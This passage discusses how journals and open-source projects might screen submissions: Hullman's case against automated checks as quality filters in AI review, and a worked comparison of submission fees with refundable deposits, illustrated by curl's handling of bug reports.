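Once a journal can check something easily, it may be tempted to treat the result as a measure of quality. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, supports using automated checks for *integrity filtering* but objects to using them for *epistemic filtering*. Integrity filtering looks for basic signs that a paper is what it appears to be, such as real citations and code that reproduces the reported numbers. Epistemic filtering ranks or rejects papers by features associated with good science, such as an analysis announced in advance or a result that survives many variations in method.

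Her main reason is that nobody has found a set of checkable features that always distinguishes good science from bad. A result may hold up across many datasets because it is true, or because all the datasets share a flaw. Good theories can also fail early tests. Copernicus's model of the solar system was at first less accurate than the Earth-centred one it eventually replaced.

Her other reason is that authors respond by shifting effort towards whatever the journal measures and away from what it doesn't, such as better theory. One paper she discusses calculates that AI makes it so easy to try different analyses that economists would need about 7,000 robustness checks per paper, instead of about 50, to keep false findings at the same rate. Reviewers would then have far more to read, with no agreed theory of how to interpret it.

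A defender of such filters could reply that editors already use worse proxies, including the author's university, and that reproducibility would be a better one than prestige. Hullman doesn't want to ban AI from review either. In her blog post *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, she notes that the machine-learning journal TMLR now receives 500 submissions in about 19 days, compared with about 60 days previously. She wants developers to state which quality a check is supposed to indicate, under what assumptions, and how the result should affect the decision, so that the community can argue about the trade-offs.

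Her objection has less force against a Lean proof, because a checked proof of the right statement establishes that the theorem is true. But the objection would apply to a journal that gave priority to every paper with Lean code. Authors might choose problems that are easy to formalise, or attach code for a minor corollary. The check would still be sound, but the journal would be using it to judge a paper's importance, which it doesn't measure.

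### Charging people to submit

Recipients can also screen submitters without knowing who they are, by making them risk money. A submitter loses a *fee* whatever happens but gets a *deposit* back if the work is valid. Suppose acceptance is worth 100 to a submitter whose work has a probability *q* of being valid. Submitting is then worthwhile with a fee *F* if 100*q* ≥ *F*, and with a deposit *D* if 100*q* ≥ (1 − *q*)*D*.

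A fee of 20 and a deposit of 25 both deter anyone whose work has less than a 20% chance of being valid. But a careful submitter with a 90% chance pays 20 under the fee and loses only 2.5 on average under the deposit. In Spence's terms, the deposit is the better signal because it costs careless people more than careful ones. Someone who sends 100 unchecked reports, of which five are valid, would gain 500 and forfeit 2,375 in deposits (95 × 25).

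The difference between a fee and a deposit grows when recipients can't read everything. If they read only a quarter of submissions and keep every fee, a fee of 20 deters everyone with less than an 80% chance, which excludes many good submitters. If they return the deposit for anything they don't read, the threshold stays at 20%, because the possible gain and the possible loss shrink by the same proportion.

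In 2025, Stenberg considered charging people a refundable fee to report flaws in curl, and expected it to slow the flood of reports considerably. He rejected the idea because it seemed hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone, because neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting the money, and because handling money is a nuisance. He also worried about losing people who had found real flaws. That worry is stronger for a project that pays no bounty, since a reporter who can gain only credit has little reason to risk $25. The fee would also be a serious expense for a student in a poor country but trivial for a company with an AI scanner.

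A project that required deposits would have to decide which reports forfeit them. If curl had refunded only confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026, about 84 reporters in 100 would have lost their money, including about 43 who had found real bugs. Keeping the deposit only when a report is fabricated or obviously unchecked would be fairer, but the maintainers would then have to judge how careful each reporter had been. Reporters would also have more reason to dispute the verdict if they had money at stake. Even without a deposit, one reporter spent months disputing curl's decision not to call a bug a vulnerability.
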